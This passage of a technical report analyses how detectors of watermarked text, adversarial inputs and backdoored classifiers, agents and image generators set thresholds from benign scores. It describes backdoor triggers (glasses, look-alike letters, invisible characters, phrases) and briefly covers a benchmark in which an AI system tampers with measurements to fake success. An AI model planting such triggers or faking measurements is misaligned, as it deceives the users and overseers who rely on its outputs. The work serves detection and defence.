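Even when benign scores really are Gaussian, the threshold contains error from the estimated mean and standard deviation. The variance of the estimated mean is σ²/n, and that of the estimated standard deviation is about σ²/(2n). For Gaussian data the two errors are independent, so the standard error of the threshold μ + zσ is

σ √((1 + z²/2) / n)

With 200 scores and a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the threshold's standard error is 0.17 standard deviations. If the threshold is one standard error too low, at 2.92, the achieved FPR is 0.18%. If it is one standard error too high, at 3.26, the achieved FPR is 0.06%. The 95% interval for the achieved FPR runs from 0.03% to 0.29%, a factor of about nine. With 1,000 scores, the one-standard-error range is 0.08% to 0.13%, and with 10,000 it is 0.092% to 0.108%.

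Heavy tails shift the rate and also increase this error. If the scores follow the Student t, a few extreme values strongly affect the estimated standard deviation, and the standard error with 200 scores rises from 0.17 to about 0.32.

Even when the Gaussian assumption is doubtful, it can be useful in small samples because it reduces the random error in the threshold. With 200 Gaussian scores, a 1% threshold set at the empirical quantile has a standard error of about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for one set from the fitted Gaussian. If the scores are not Gaussian, the fit also introduces a systematic error. More data reduces the random error but not the systematic one, so the case for using the empirical quantile gets stronger as the sample grows.

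When a held-out test produces no false alarms, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the FPR. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so zero false alarms in 1,000 inputs are compatible with an FPR of up to 0.3%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. A detector whose true FPR is at the limit would pass such a test only 5% of the time, so its FPR has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing.

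*TANGO* (2026), a paper on marking the output of a type of language model, tested its detector on 500 ordinary texts. It flagged none of them at a threshold of z > 4, where the Gaussian predicts an FPR of 0.003%. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.74% on the FPR, slightly above the 0.6% from the rule of three because it comes from a two-sided interval. This bound is more than 200 times the predicted rate, so 500 texts are too few to confirm the prediction. The scores also had a mean of −0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.08, instead of 0 and 1. *TANGO* concludes that the Gaussian overstates the false alarm rate here, which is the safer error.

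### When the Gaussian understated the false positive rate

Some of the largest checks of a Gaussian threshold come from text watermarking. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens (words or pieces of words) select a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the language model favours green tokens as it writes. Ordinary text should contain a share γ of green tokens, so a detector that counts S green tokens among T computes the score z = (S − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The mean and standard deviation come from theory, so a wrong FPR cannot result from estimating them on too few benign scores.

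Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that earlier work had checked false alarms on only about 500 unmarked texts. They tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each with ten different keys, making a million tests for each setting. The actual false positive rates were much higher than the nominal ones. The gap narrowed when the green list depended on more preceding tokens, but they estimate that reliable p-values would require far more than eight, which would make the watermark easier to destroy by editing the text.

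One of the two causes they identify is that the Gaussian only approximates a count, and does so poorly for short texts and in the far tail. With 256 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary green, the Gaussian threshold for a false positive rate of 0.001% is 93.55 green tokens. Even if the tokens are independent, the exact binomial probability of 94 or more is 0.0021%, about twice the nominal rate.

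The other cause is repetition. When a phrase or a line break recurs in the same context, the detector counts the same green token again as if it were new evidence. One ordinary text about a genus of insects contained a long run of repeated tokens, and its p-value was 10⁻²¹. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with exact distributions, binomial for the green-list method and gamma for a second scheme, which reduced the gap between achieved and nominal FPRs but did not close it. After they also made the detector skip repeated combinations of context and token, the rates agreed in every setting except the one with a fixed green list, where a slight excess remained. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the same gamma distribution for its test.

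*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) found a similar effect with a watermark that assigns a score to each byte of the text. Wang and Li tested human writing from five collections with five keys. The nominal FPR at z > 2 is 2.28%. When the detector counted repeated bytes every time, the actual FPR was 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German, and the scores had standard deviations of 1.33 and 1.14 respectively, instead of 1. Counting each combination of context and byte only once brought the FPR to between 1.9% and 2.4% on all five collections.

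The German case shows why testing shape alone is not enough. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.14 exceeds 2 in 4.0% of cases, so the extra width is enough to explain the excess. A Lilliefors test estimates the standard deviation from the data, so it could pass these scores even though the threshold was set for a standard deviation of 1. A detector whose mean and standard deviation come from theory or an older benign sample needs a test against those specific values.

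*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) reports an earlier case from network monitoring. A threshold of p < 0.01 under a fitted Gaussian should have produced two alerts but produced more than 60. Some of these may have been real anomalies, though the paper attributes the excess to tails much thicker than the Gaussian's. It also points to the fitting method, which discards the most outlying 15% of observations before estimating the mean and covariance.

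Discarding extreme scores protects the fit against hidden anomalies in the supposedly benign data, but it can make the threshold too low. If a builder removes the most extreme 15% of perfectly Gaussian scores and does not correct for this, the estimated standard deviation is 72% of the true one. A threshold set for a 1% FPR then produces an FPR of 4.7%.

### Transforming the scores or using their ranks

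For skewed scores, a transformation may be enough. Taking logarithms of the log-normal scores in the first table makes them exactly Gaussian and removes the whole error. Membership inference attacks use a logit transform of the model's confidence for the same purpose. After any transformation, the builder should check whether the new scores are Gaussian.

A threshold based on ranks needs no assumption about shape. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use one in a detector of adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a classifier err. Their score measures inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. They sort n benign calibration scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the k-th, where

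k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the detector flags any score above the threshold. Researchers call this kind of calibration conformal.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration scores and the new benign score are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and the detector flags it only if its rank is above k. The probability of flagging it is therefore (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability.

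Very low FPRs require many scores. The minimum is 99 benign scores for α = 1%, 999 for 0.1%, and 9,999 for 0.01%. At the minimum, the threshold is the highest benign score. With fewer scores, k exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never flags anything.

With the minimum number of scores, the FPR can still vary widely between detectors, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 scores the average is 0.1%, but the FPR of a particular detector exceeds 0.2% with probability 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or 14%, and exceeds 0.3% with probability 5%. With 9,999 scores the standard deviation of the achieved FPR is about 0.03 percentage points. That is similar to the error of a Gaussian fit to 1,000 truly Gaussian scores, so setting the threshold without the Gaussian requires roughly ten times as much data at this FPR.

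Yun and colleagues measured the variation at a nominal FPR of 5%. They calibrated on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, tested on another 5,000, and found an FPR of 5.58% (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). With 100 calibration images, the achieved FPR had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and one calibration set in twenty gave an FPR above 8.3%. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.59 points.

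They also tested what happens when the benign images change after calibration. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, but heavy pixelation raised the FPR from the nominal 5% to 78.8%, and Gaussian noise raised it to 35.0%. Recalibrating on images with the same change brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4% for all five changes they tried. A threshold from a fitted Gaussian would also be vulnerable to changes in the benign images.

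Benign data can also come from several sources. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for identifying text from a particular language model. A threshold that flagged about 0.9% of text from the unmarked version of the OLMoE model flagged 4.7% of human text, 4.1% of text from another model family, and 4.5% of text from a harmlessly modified version of OLMoE. On a DeepSeek model, the corresponding figures were 2.9%, 1.8% and 3.2%. The paper proposes calculating a 1% threshold for each benign source and using the highest, though this lowers the detection rate.

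Pooling the sources instead controls only the average FPR over the mixture. A source that makes up 5% of the pool could have an FPR of 20% while the average remains at 1%, if the other sources produce no false alarms. Using the highest per-source threshold protects every source in the calibration data, but not sources missing from it.

### Mixtures and other fitted distributions

If the scores form two humps, a single Gaussian is the wrong model, but a mixture of two may fit. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used a mixture to separate benign cases from anomalies. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates measurements to make a task appear successful when it is not. One of the paper's datasets consists of short programs in which a diamond may leave a vault while the sensors still report it as present. The detector has to distinguish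 these cases from programs in which the diamond is still there.

The paper fitted two Gaussians to the unlabelled scores, one for genuine cases and one for tampered ones, and set the threshold so that 5% of tampered cases would pass undetected. The actual miss rates for two detectors were 3.8% and 3.5%, so their TPRs were 96.2% and 96.5%. The paper gives no FPRs for these thresholds, but they could be high, since the detectors had AUROCs of 93% and 91%. Under the binormal model with equal standard deviations, a detector with an AUROC of 93% has to flag a third of genuine cases to catch 95% of tampered ones.

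The mixture lets a builder aim for a particular miss rate without labelled anomalies, which is not possible with a fit to benign data alone. But there must be enough anomalies to form a separate hump in the scores. Among the training cases where all measurements looked good, there was one tampered case for every four genuine ones. With 100 anomalies in a million inputs, a second Gaussian would probably describe some feature of the benign scores instead. Roger and colleagues also warn that real data may be harder, because each group could form several clusters.

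Another option is to replace the Gaussian with a different family of distributions. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) did this in a contest to detect image classifiers with a hidden backdoor, which makes the classifier give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains the attacker's trigger. For each class, the method searches for internal activations that make the classifier as confident as possible. A backdoored model should have one class with an unusually high score. The method sets aside the highest score, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and flags the model as backdoored if the highest score has a p-value below 0.08. It classified 78% of the models correctly, one percentage point behind the winning entry.

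Nafisi and colleagues tried all the candidate distributions in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and kept the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored models. That is reasonable for a contest judged on accuracy, but it does not show that the exponential fits the scores of clean models. Even with a good fit, the cut-off of 0.08 would not mean an FPR of 8%, because the method selects the highest score to test. Among ten independent draws from the same exponential, the largest has a p-value below 0.08 in 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57% of cases. The cut-off is better understood as a tuned setting. The paper reports no FPR, so the 78% could combine very different rates of false alarms and misses.

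Choosing the family by separation also ties the detector to the anomalies used in the comparison. A family that places the threshold well for one set of backdoors may place it badly for another, which loses much of the advantage of fitting only benign data. It is safer to choose the family on benign scores, paying most attention to the upper tail, and then count false alarms on benign data not used in the choice. Trying a hundred families on one small sample is still risky because several will fit the middle of the distribution about equally well but differ in the tail.

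### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to model the tail without describing the rest of the distribution. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the builder picks a high starting point u and keeps only the benign scores above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which these scores exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution when u is high enough:

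P(S > u + y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. A negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit, and a positive ξ gives one that falls off as a power law, as with the Student t above, for which ξ is 0.2. When ξ is 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β), a special case that *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) also points out. If λ is the share of benign scores above u, the detector's threshold for an FPR of α is

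τ = u + (β/ξ) · ((α/λ)^(−ξ) − 1)

*Detection of Anomalous Network Nodes via Hierarchical Prediction and Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the main argument for this approach. If the true tail follows a power law and the detector assumes a faster decay, large benign values appear anomalous and cause false alarms. The generalized Pareto distribution covers both kinds of tail, and fitting it to the data determines which one to use. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) proves that the generalized Pareto approximation holds under weak conditions when the score is a surprisal, the negative logarithm of an input's probability. The result applies to large samples and requires accurate parameter estimates.

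The tail is hard to estimate accurately because most of the data lie below u. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows a recommendation to start the tail at the 98% quantile. With 1,000 benign scores, that leaves 20 for estimating two parameters. The standard error of the estimate of ξ is then about (1 + ξ)/√20, or 0.27 if the true value is 0.2, so it is hard to tell a power-law tail from an exponential one.

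The uncertainty grows as the builder extrapolates further into the tail. For an FPR of 0.01%, the correct threshold in this example is 9.4β above u. With β held fixed, the threshold would be only 4.4β above u if the estimate of ξ were one standard error too low, and 23.5β above u if it were one standard error too high. The low threshold would cause many false alarms, and the high one would miss many anomalies. With 50,000 benign scores, 1,000 lie in the tail and the standard error of ξ falls to 0.04. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) also reports that some methods in its comparison could not calculate the parameters at all.

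A tail fit is most attractive at FPRs too low for a rank-based threshold, but there is little evidence of how well it works there. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), on monitoring data streams for contamination, fits the generalized Pareto distribution to benign scores alone and notes that, with N benign scores, the fit could in principle set thresholds for FPRs below 1/N. The paper tests calibration only at 1% and 0.1%. Confirming a lower FPR requires enough held-out benign data to apply the rule of three, and a builder with that much data could usually set the threshold by rank.

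## Backdoored image classifiers: a Gaussian fitted to benign entropy

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model so that it works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as a person with privileged access. It identifies people correctly when they don't wear the glasses, so an accuracy test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor. The danger is greatest for users who download a model or pay someone else to train one.

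Such users do not know what the trigger looks like and have no triggered examples, but they can collect clean images. STRIP therefore sets its threshold by fitting a Gaussian to entropy scores from clean images alone. It checks each input while the classifier is in use and needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

### How STRIP scores an image

STRIP blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the classifier recognizes handwritten digits, the trigger is a small square in the corner, and the attacker's target class is 7. The predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but were all 7 when they added the square to the 8.

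The score is based on Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the classifier gives class i the probability yᵢ for the n-th blend, the entropy of that prediction is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and STRIP averages it over the blends:

H = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N

The entropy is 0 bits when the classifier assigns all probability to one class, 1 bit when it splits probability evenly between two, and 3.32 bits when it splits it evenly among ten. Low entropy indicates a trigger, so the score in this report's convention is −H. The thresholds below are entropies, and STRIP flags inputs whose entropy is at or below them.

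The formula measures how certain each prediction is and does not compare the predictions with each other. If the classifier confidently called one blend a 3 and the next a 5, H would still be close to zero. This matters for handwritten digits, where the mean benign entropy was only about 0.2 bits, roughly that of a prediction split 97% to 3%.

To set the threshold, the user fits a Gaussian to the entropies of clean images and chooses a false rejection rate. Gao and colleagues use this term for the share of benign inputs that STRIP flags, so it is the FPR. Their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that STRIP lets through, which is the miss rate. For an FPR of α the threshold is

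H_threshold = μ − z_α σ

where z_α is 2.326 for α = 1%. The user can also choose N from benign data, by increasing it until the standard deviation of the benign entropies hardly changes. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough. They added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

### Results on digits, objects and traffic signs

Gao and colleagues tested on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each trigger they used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, and made 100 blends of each image. The backdoors worked on at least 99.8% of triggered images and hardly changed accuracy on clean ones. The last column below is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

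| Dataset and trigger | Benign mean | Standard deviation | Threshold at 1% nominal FPR | Miss rate | Nominal FPR at which the threshold reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% | 0.40% |
| MNIST, image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% | 0.02% |
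| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% | 0.26% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% FPR always kept the miss rate below 1%, but the miss rate for the square trigger on MNIST was 1.85%. Raising the nominal FPR to 3% reduced it to 0.75%, and using a deeper network eliminated the misses at a nominal 1%. Where STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 0.15% by the rule of three.

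Some misses are harmless because the trigger doesn't work. Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that STRIP had missed on a shallow CIFAR-10 network, and six of them did not produce the attacker's chosen label. A miss rate that counts every triggered image therefore overstates how often an attack succeeds undetected.

On CIFAR-10, the entropies of triggered and benign images were so far apart that the Gaussian was hardly needed. With the large trigger, the highest triggered entropy was 0.005 and the lowest benign one was 0.092, so any threshold between them would have made no errors on the test images. The Gaussian threshold for a 1% FPR was 0.38, which only added false alarms. Gao and colleagues' headline result of 0% for both error rates refers to a threshold in the gap, not to the thresholds in the table. They mention the lowest benign entropy as one possible choice. If that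 minimum is taken over 2,000 clean images, a new clean image has about a 0.05% chance of falling below it.

For a much larger trigger, a cartoon cat covering the whole image at 70% transparency, the lowest benign entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024. This gap is so small that a new sample could easily close it.

### Is the benign entropy Gaussian?

Gao and colleagues call it reasonable to assume a normal distribution and say that their histograms confirm it, but they report no test of normality. Their table lists nominal false positive rates, and they do not report what share of new clean images fell below each Gaussian threshold.

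The reported figures allow a rough check of the lower tail on CIFAR-10. For the small trigger, the lowest of 2,000 benign entropies was 0.029, and the fitted Gaussian predicts 1.7 values below that. For the large trigger, the lowest was 0.092, and the Gaussian predicts 1.0 values below that. Both minimums are consistent with the Gaussian, but one extreme value per trigger is weak evidence.

On MNIST, the fitted Gaussian cannot be right near the threshold, because it puts 0.39% of benign images (about eight in 2,000) below zero, and entropy is never negative. For the heart trigger at a nominal FPR of 0.5%, the threshold is 0.0057, and the fit puts only 0.1% of benign images between zero and the threshold. The achieved FPR could be near 0.5% if the images that the fit places below zero actually have entropies just above zero, or 0.1% if they have entropies above the threshold. The threshold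 is also so low that STRIP missed 1.5% of triggered images, after missing none at a nominal FPR of 1%.

At still lower rates, the threshold becomes negative. Gao and colleagues note that this happens for the square on MNIST at a nominal FPR of 0.05%, and they did not evaluate that setting. By the same formula, the thresholds for both MNIST triggers and for GTSRB are negative at 0.1%, and all five thresholds are negative at 0.01%. A detector with a negative threshold flags nothing, so its FPR and TPR are both zero. Users who need such a low FPR would have to transform the entropies or set the threshold by rank.

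An attacker who knows the score can manipulate it. When Gao and colleagues tested this, the benign entropies no longer looked Gaussian, and they suggest using that as a warning sign. This check would require comparison with untampered models, since the MNIST entropies cannot be exactly Gaussian either. Gao and colleagues also say that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes of input.

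### Malware: no better than chance at a 3% FPR

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, applied STRIP to a classifier that labels Android apps as malicious or benign. Their dataset had about 150,000 apps, each described by 10,000 binary features. Their baseline test used a conventional backdoor, which applies to any malware carrying the trigger and made the classifier label it benign 99.98% of the time. They ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered samples, mixing each with 100 clean ones, and averaged the results of five runs. They had first checked their copy of STRIP on CIFAR-10, so a programming error is unlikely to explain their results on the apps.

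STRIP's AUROC was 80.1%. It missed 33.5% of triggered samples at a 15% FPR and 97.0% at a 3% FPR. Random flagging would also catch 3% of triggered samples at a 3% FPR, while a detector with STRIP's AUROC would catch about 25% under the binormal model with equal standard deviations.

The AUROC is much better than chance because 63.5% of the triggered samples had entropies between the 3% and 15% thresholds, compared with 12% of the clean ones. The triggered samples had fairly low entropies, but a small group of clean samples had even lower ones. The stricter threshold therefore removed nearly all the correct alarms, whereas someone who saw only the AUROC would probably expect it to give fewer but more reliable alarms.

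Yang and colleagues suggest that the sparse binary features may be responsible. An average app has only about 50 of the 10,000 features. STRIP mixes two apps by adding their feature values, and the sum can be unlike any real app, partly because a feature that both apps have gets the value 2, which never occurs in the data. The classifier may then be uncertain even when the trigger is present, which raises the entropy of triggered samples. A blend of two photographs is also unnatural, but the image classifiers still recognised the trigger in it.

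They suggest this possibility but did not test it. It also does not explain why some clean samples had such low entropies. One reason might be that about nine in ten apps in the dataset are benign. If a harmless app is mixed mostly with other harmless apps, a two-class classifier could confidently classify every mixture as benign, producing the low entropy that STRIP treats as a sign of a trigger.

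### Later evaluations

STRIP's original results came from simple triggers that were the same on every image. It performed much worse in later tests that covered more kinds of trigger. *SCALE-UP* (2023) reports AUROCs for STRIP from 47.5% to 98.9% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average of 75.8%. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 74.5%.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested several of the same attacks on CIFAR-10. Both used the official STRIP code and similar networks, but some of their AUROCs differ widely.

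| Attack | Trigger | Liu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 79.0% | 93.1% |
| Blended | Fixed pattern mixed into the image | 72.6% | 45.3% |
| Input-aware | Different for each image | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| WaNet | Change that people can hardly see | 39.5% | 46.9% |

An AUROC of 28.3% means that triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP assumes. This makes sense if blending destroys a trigger made for one particular image, but then Hou and colleagues' AUROC of 96.2% for the same attack is surprising. The choice of network may explain part of the difference. On a 200-class set of ImageNet photographs, Liu and colleagues found that the AUROC for this attack rose from 42.1% to 94.4% when they replaced a convolutional network with a transformer. A user who has only clean images cannot tell whether triggered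 images will have higher or lower entropy.

All three papers propose rival detectors, so their authors had little reason to make STRIP perform as well as it could. The papers rely mainly on AUROC, which doesn't measure how well the Gaussian threshold works. Liu and colleagues add an F1 score, but they calculate it at the best threshold for each test set rather than at the Gaussian one.

STRIP still works well where its assumption holds. *STEP* (2026) tested it on a speaker recognition model and found AUROCs of 99.97% and 100% for two triggers that add the same sound to every recording. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to speech recognition by mixing other signals into the audio and still estimates the threshold from the entropies of benign samples.

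Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested STRIP on an AI agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps when the trigger was an icon in a fixed corner, at a measured FPR of 1.1%. For the four other kinds of trigger, it caught at most 16.9%. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted only steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

Kou and colleagues' own detector measures how much the agent's internal state changes when they alter the instruction or blur part of the screen. They compared it with a simpler detector that uses only the Mahalanobis distance of that state from the mean of clean states. Both detectors used thresholds set by rank on clean data. For a trigger that appeared at random positions, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 99.1% for their detector and 98.9% for the simpler one. But at a nominal FPR of 1%, their detector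 caught 96.2% of triggered steps and the simpler one caught 53.2%. They explain that their detector starts with a check based on the Mahalanobis distance and then gives most clean steps the same lowest score, so its AUROC mainly reflects that check. At a nominal FPR of 0.5%, the TPR fell to 70.2% for their detector and 27.6% for the simpler one. They claim detection only at 1%, because at 0.5% their threshold depended on just one or two clean scores.

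## Backdoored text-to-image prompts: a threshold in benign standard deviations

An image generator can have the same kind of backdoor as an image classifier, with the trigger in the text prompt. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, usually 50 or 100, guided by the prompt. Training such a model is expensive, so many users download versions of open models like Stable Diffusion that other people have modified. The trigger may be an invisible character, a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, or an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat". The backdoor can replace the whole picture or change only one object, a small patch or the style.

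The user can inspect the model's internal activity but, as with STRIP, has only benign examples for calibration. Two recent detectors fit a Gaussian to the scores of benign prompts and flag any prompt that scores more than m standard deviations above the mean. If benign scores follow the fitted Gaussian, m determines the false positive rate.

| m | Nominal FPR | Expected false alarms in 1,000 benign prompts | Highest possible accuracy on a balanced test | FPR if scores are log-normal |
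|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 115 | 94.2% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 23 | 98.9% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The fourth column assumes that the detector catches every triggered prompt, so false alarms are its only errors. The last column uses the same skewed distribution as the earlier table of wrong tails. The skew barely changes the number of false alarms at m = 1.2, but multiplies it by eleven at m = 3.

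### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues explain in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025) why methods like STRIP do not transfer well to image generators. STRIP relies on the trigger dominating the output whatever else the input contains, but if a backdoor changes only a patch of the picture, the rest still varies with the prompt. These methods would also have to generate several images for every prompt, which is slow.

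Their detector, NaviT2I, looks for a single word that affects the model's internal activity far more than the others do. It replaces each token of the prompt in turn with a padding token, skipping common words such as "a" and "on", and runs only the first denoising step. For each layer, it takes the average absolute difference between the outputs with and without the token, and it adds these differences over the layers to get δ. (For convolutional layers it first averages the outputs over the image area.) Removing an important word changes the activity of a clean model too, so NaviT2I divides δ by the distance D between the text embeddings of the two prompts. For a prompt c, with cₖ as the version that lacks token k, the value is

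Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / D(c, cₖ)

and the score of the whole prompt is

S = max(V) / mean(V′)

where V′ contains the values below the 75th percentile. A prompt in which one token stands out gets a high score.

Zhai and colleagues chose the first step partly because the prompt has the most influence early on. When they switched between a triggered and a benign prompt during one generation, the finished picture matched the prompt used first, even if that prompt was used for fewer steps. Using the first step also saves time. Their test captions had about six scored tokens each, so NaviT2I needed about seven denoising steps and 1.2 seconds per prompt. UFID, a competing method that generates four images from altered versions of the prompt and compares them, took 33 seconds.

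NaviT2I fits a Gaussian to the scores of clean prompts and sets its threshold 1.2 standard deviations from the mean (m = 1.2), a value that Zhai and colleagues describe as balancing precision and recall. The nominal FPR of 11.5% is high for a filter applied to ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the detector caught all of them, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would contain a trigger.

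### Evidence for NaviT2I's fit

The main paper does not test whether the benign scores are Gaussian, and the formula gives reasons to doubt that they are. The score can never be below 1, because the largest value cannot be smaller than the average of the lower ones. It also uses a maximum, which tends to grow with the number of tokens, so long benign prompts may score higher than short ones. A Gaussian fitted to short captions could then produce too many false alarms on longer prompts.

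The accuracy figures give some evidence about the threshold. For most attacks, Zhai and colleagues took 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and put triggers into half of them. For the two attacks tied to particular objects, they used captions that mention a cat or a car, and kept a triggered caption only if it activated the backdoor.

| Attack | Trigger | What the backdoor changes | AUROC | Accuracy |
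|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike letter | Whole image | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling | Look-alike letter | Style | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| BadT2I | Invisible character | Part of the image | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I | "I like this photo." | Part of the image | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | "kitty" | Whole image | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | Whole image | 99.9% | 98.9% |
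| Personalization backdoor | "* car" | Object | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | Object | 85.5% | 71.7% |

The average AUROC was 96.3%. The best competing method, a version of T2IShield, averaged 78.0%. T2IShield looks for trigger words that distort the model's attention to the rest of the prompt. But accuracy differed by almost eight points between the two attacks with an AUROC of 99.9%.

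For "mignneko", an accuracy of 98.9% means 11 errors among 1,000 prompts. Even if all 11 were false alarms, the FPR on the 500 benign prompts was at most 2.2%, about a fifth of the nominal rate. The FPR for the first Rickrolling attack also differs from the nominal rate. At the nominal 11.5%, the detector would have to miss 6.1% of the triggered prompts to reach an accuracy of 91.2%. Every missed prompt would score below every falsely flagged one, so at least 0.7% of the benign-triggered pairs would be in the wrong order, and AUROC could not exceed 99.3%. If the published accuracy and AUROC come from the same prompts, the FPR was instead either below 1% or between 16% and 18%.

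Sampling error is too small to explain these gaps. With a true FPR of 11.5%, the measured rate on 500 prompts would usually fall between 9% and 14%. Moderate skew cannot explain them either, because it barely changes the FPR at m = 1.2. The calibration prompts may have differed from the test prompts, or a few extreme benign scores may have inflated the standard deviation. The same m appears to have produced quite different FPRs on different backdoored models.

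The score itself is the main problem in the weaker results. If the FPR for EvilEdit was close to nominal, the detector missed about 45% of the triggered prompts. It missed about 30% for the BadT2I sentence.

### Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning: predicting the next step

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use benign data to train a small neural network as well as to set the threshold. Their method, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), trains the network on benign runs to predict how the generator's internal state will change from one step to the next. A backdoor should cause changes that the network fails to predict.

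NDDL describes each step with a vector rₜ of summary statistics computed from the cross-attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise. The cross-attention weights measure how much each word influences each part of the image. The latent is the compressed image in progress, and the predicted noise is the model's estimate of the noise to remove from it. The statistics include the entropy of the attention weights, the size of each latent channel, and the energy of the predicted noise at different spatial frequencies. NDDL normalises the statistics with medians from benign runs, so that a few unusual runs have little effect on the scale.

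The network G takes the current vector and the step number and predicts the change to the next vector. With d entries in the vector, the prediction and its error are

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d

NDDL divides part of the generation into short windows, averages Eₜ within each, and takes the largest average as the score, because averaging over the whole generation could hide a brief disturbance. Like NaviT2I, it fits a Gaussian to the scores of benign prompts and sets the threshold at μ + mσ.

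To justify the score, Li and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose that at some step the network's error on the normal dynamics is at most η and the backdoor shifts the state by δ. Then the prediction error is at most η on a benign run and at least δ − η on a backdoored one, so the two cannot overlap if δ exceeds 2η. The bound applies to single steps and assumes that the network remains accurate for states along a backdoored run, which were not in its training data. It also does not specify how benign scores are distributed below η, so it does not justify fitting a Gaussian to them.

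### NDDL's results and the missing m

For each attack, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 triggered ones from DiffusionDB, a public collection of image prompts. They measured accuracy and AUROC for NDDL and four other detectors, including NaviT2I and STEDF, which checks the generation process for abnormal patterns across space and time. The results below are for Stable Diffusion v1.5.

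| Attack | NaviT2I, AUROC | STEDF, AUROC | NDDL, AUROC | NDDL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 96.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 95.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA ("cool car") | 91.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 89.1% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
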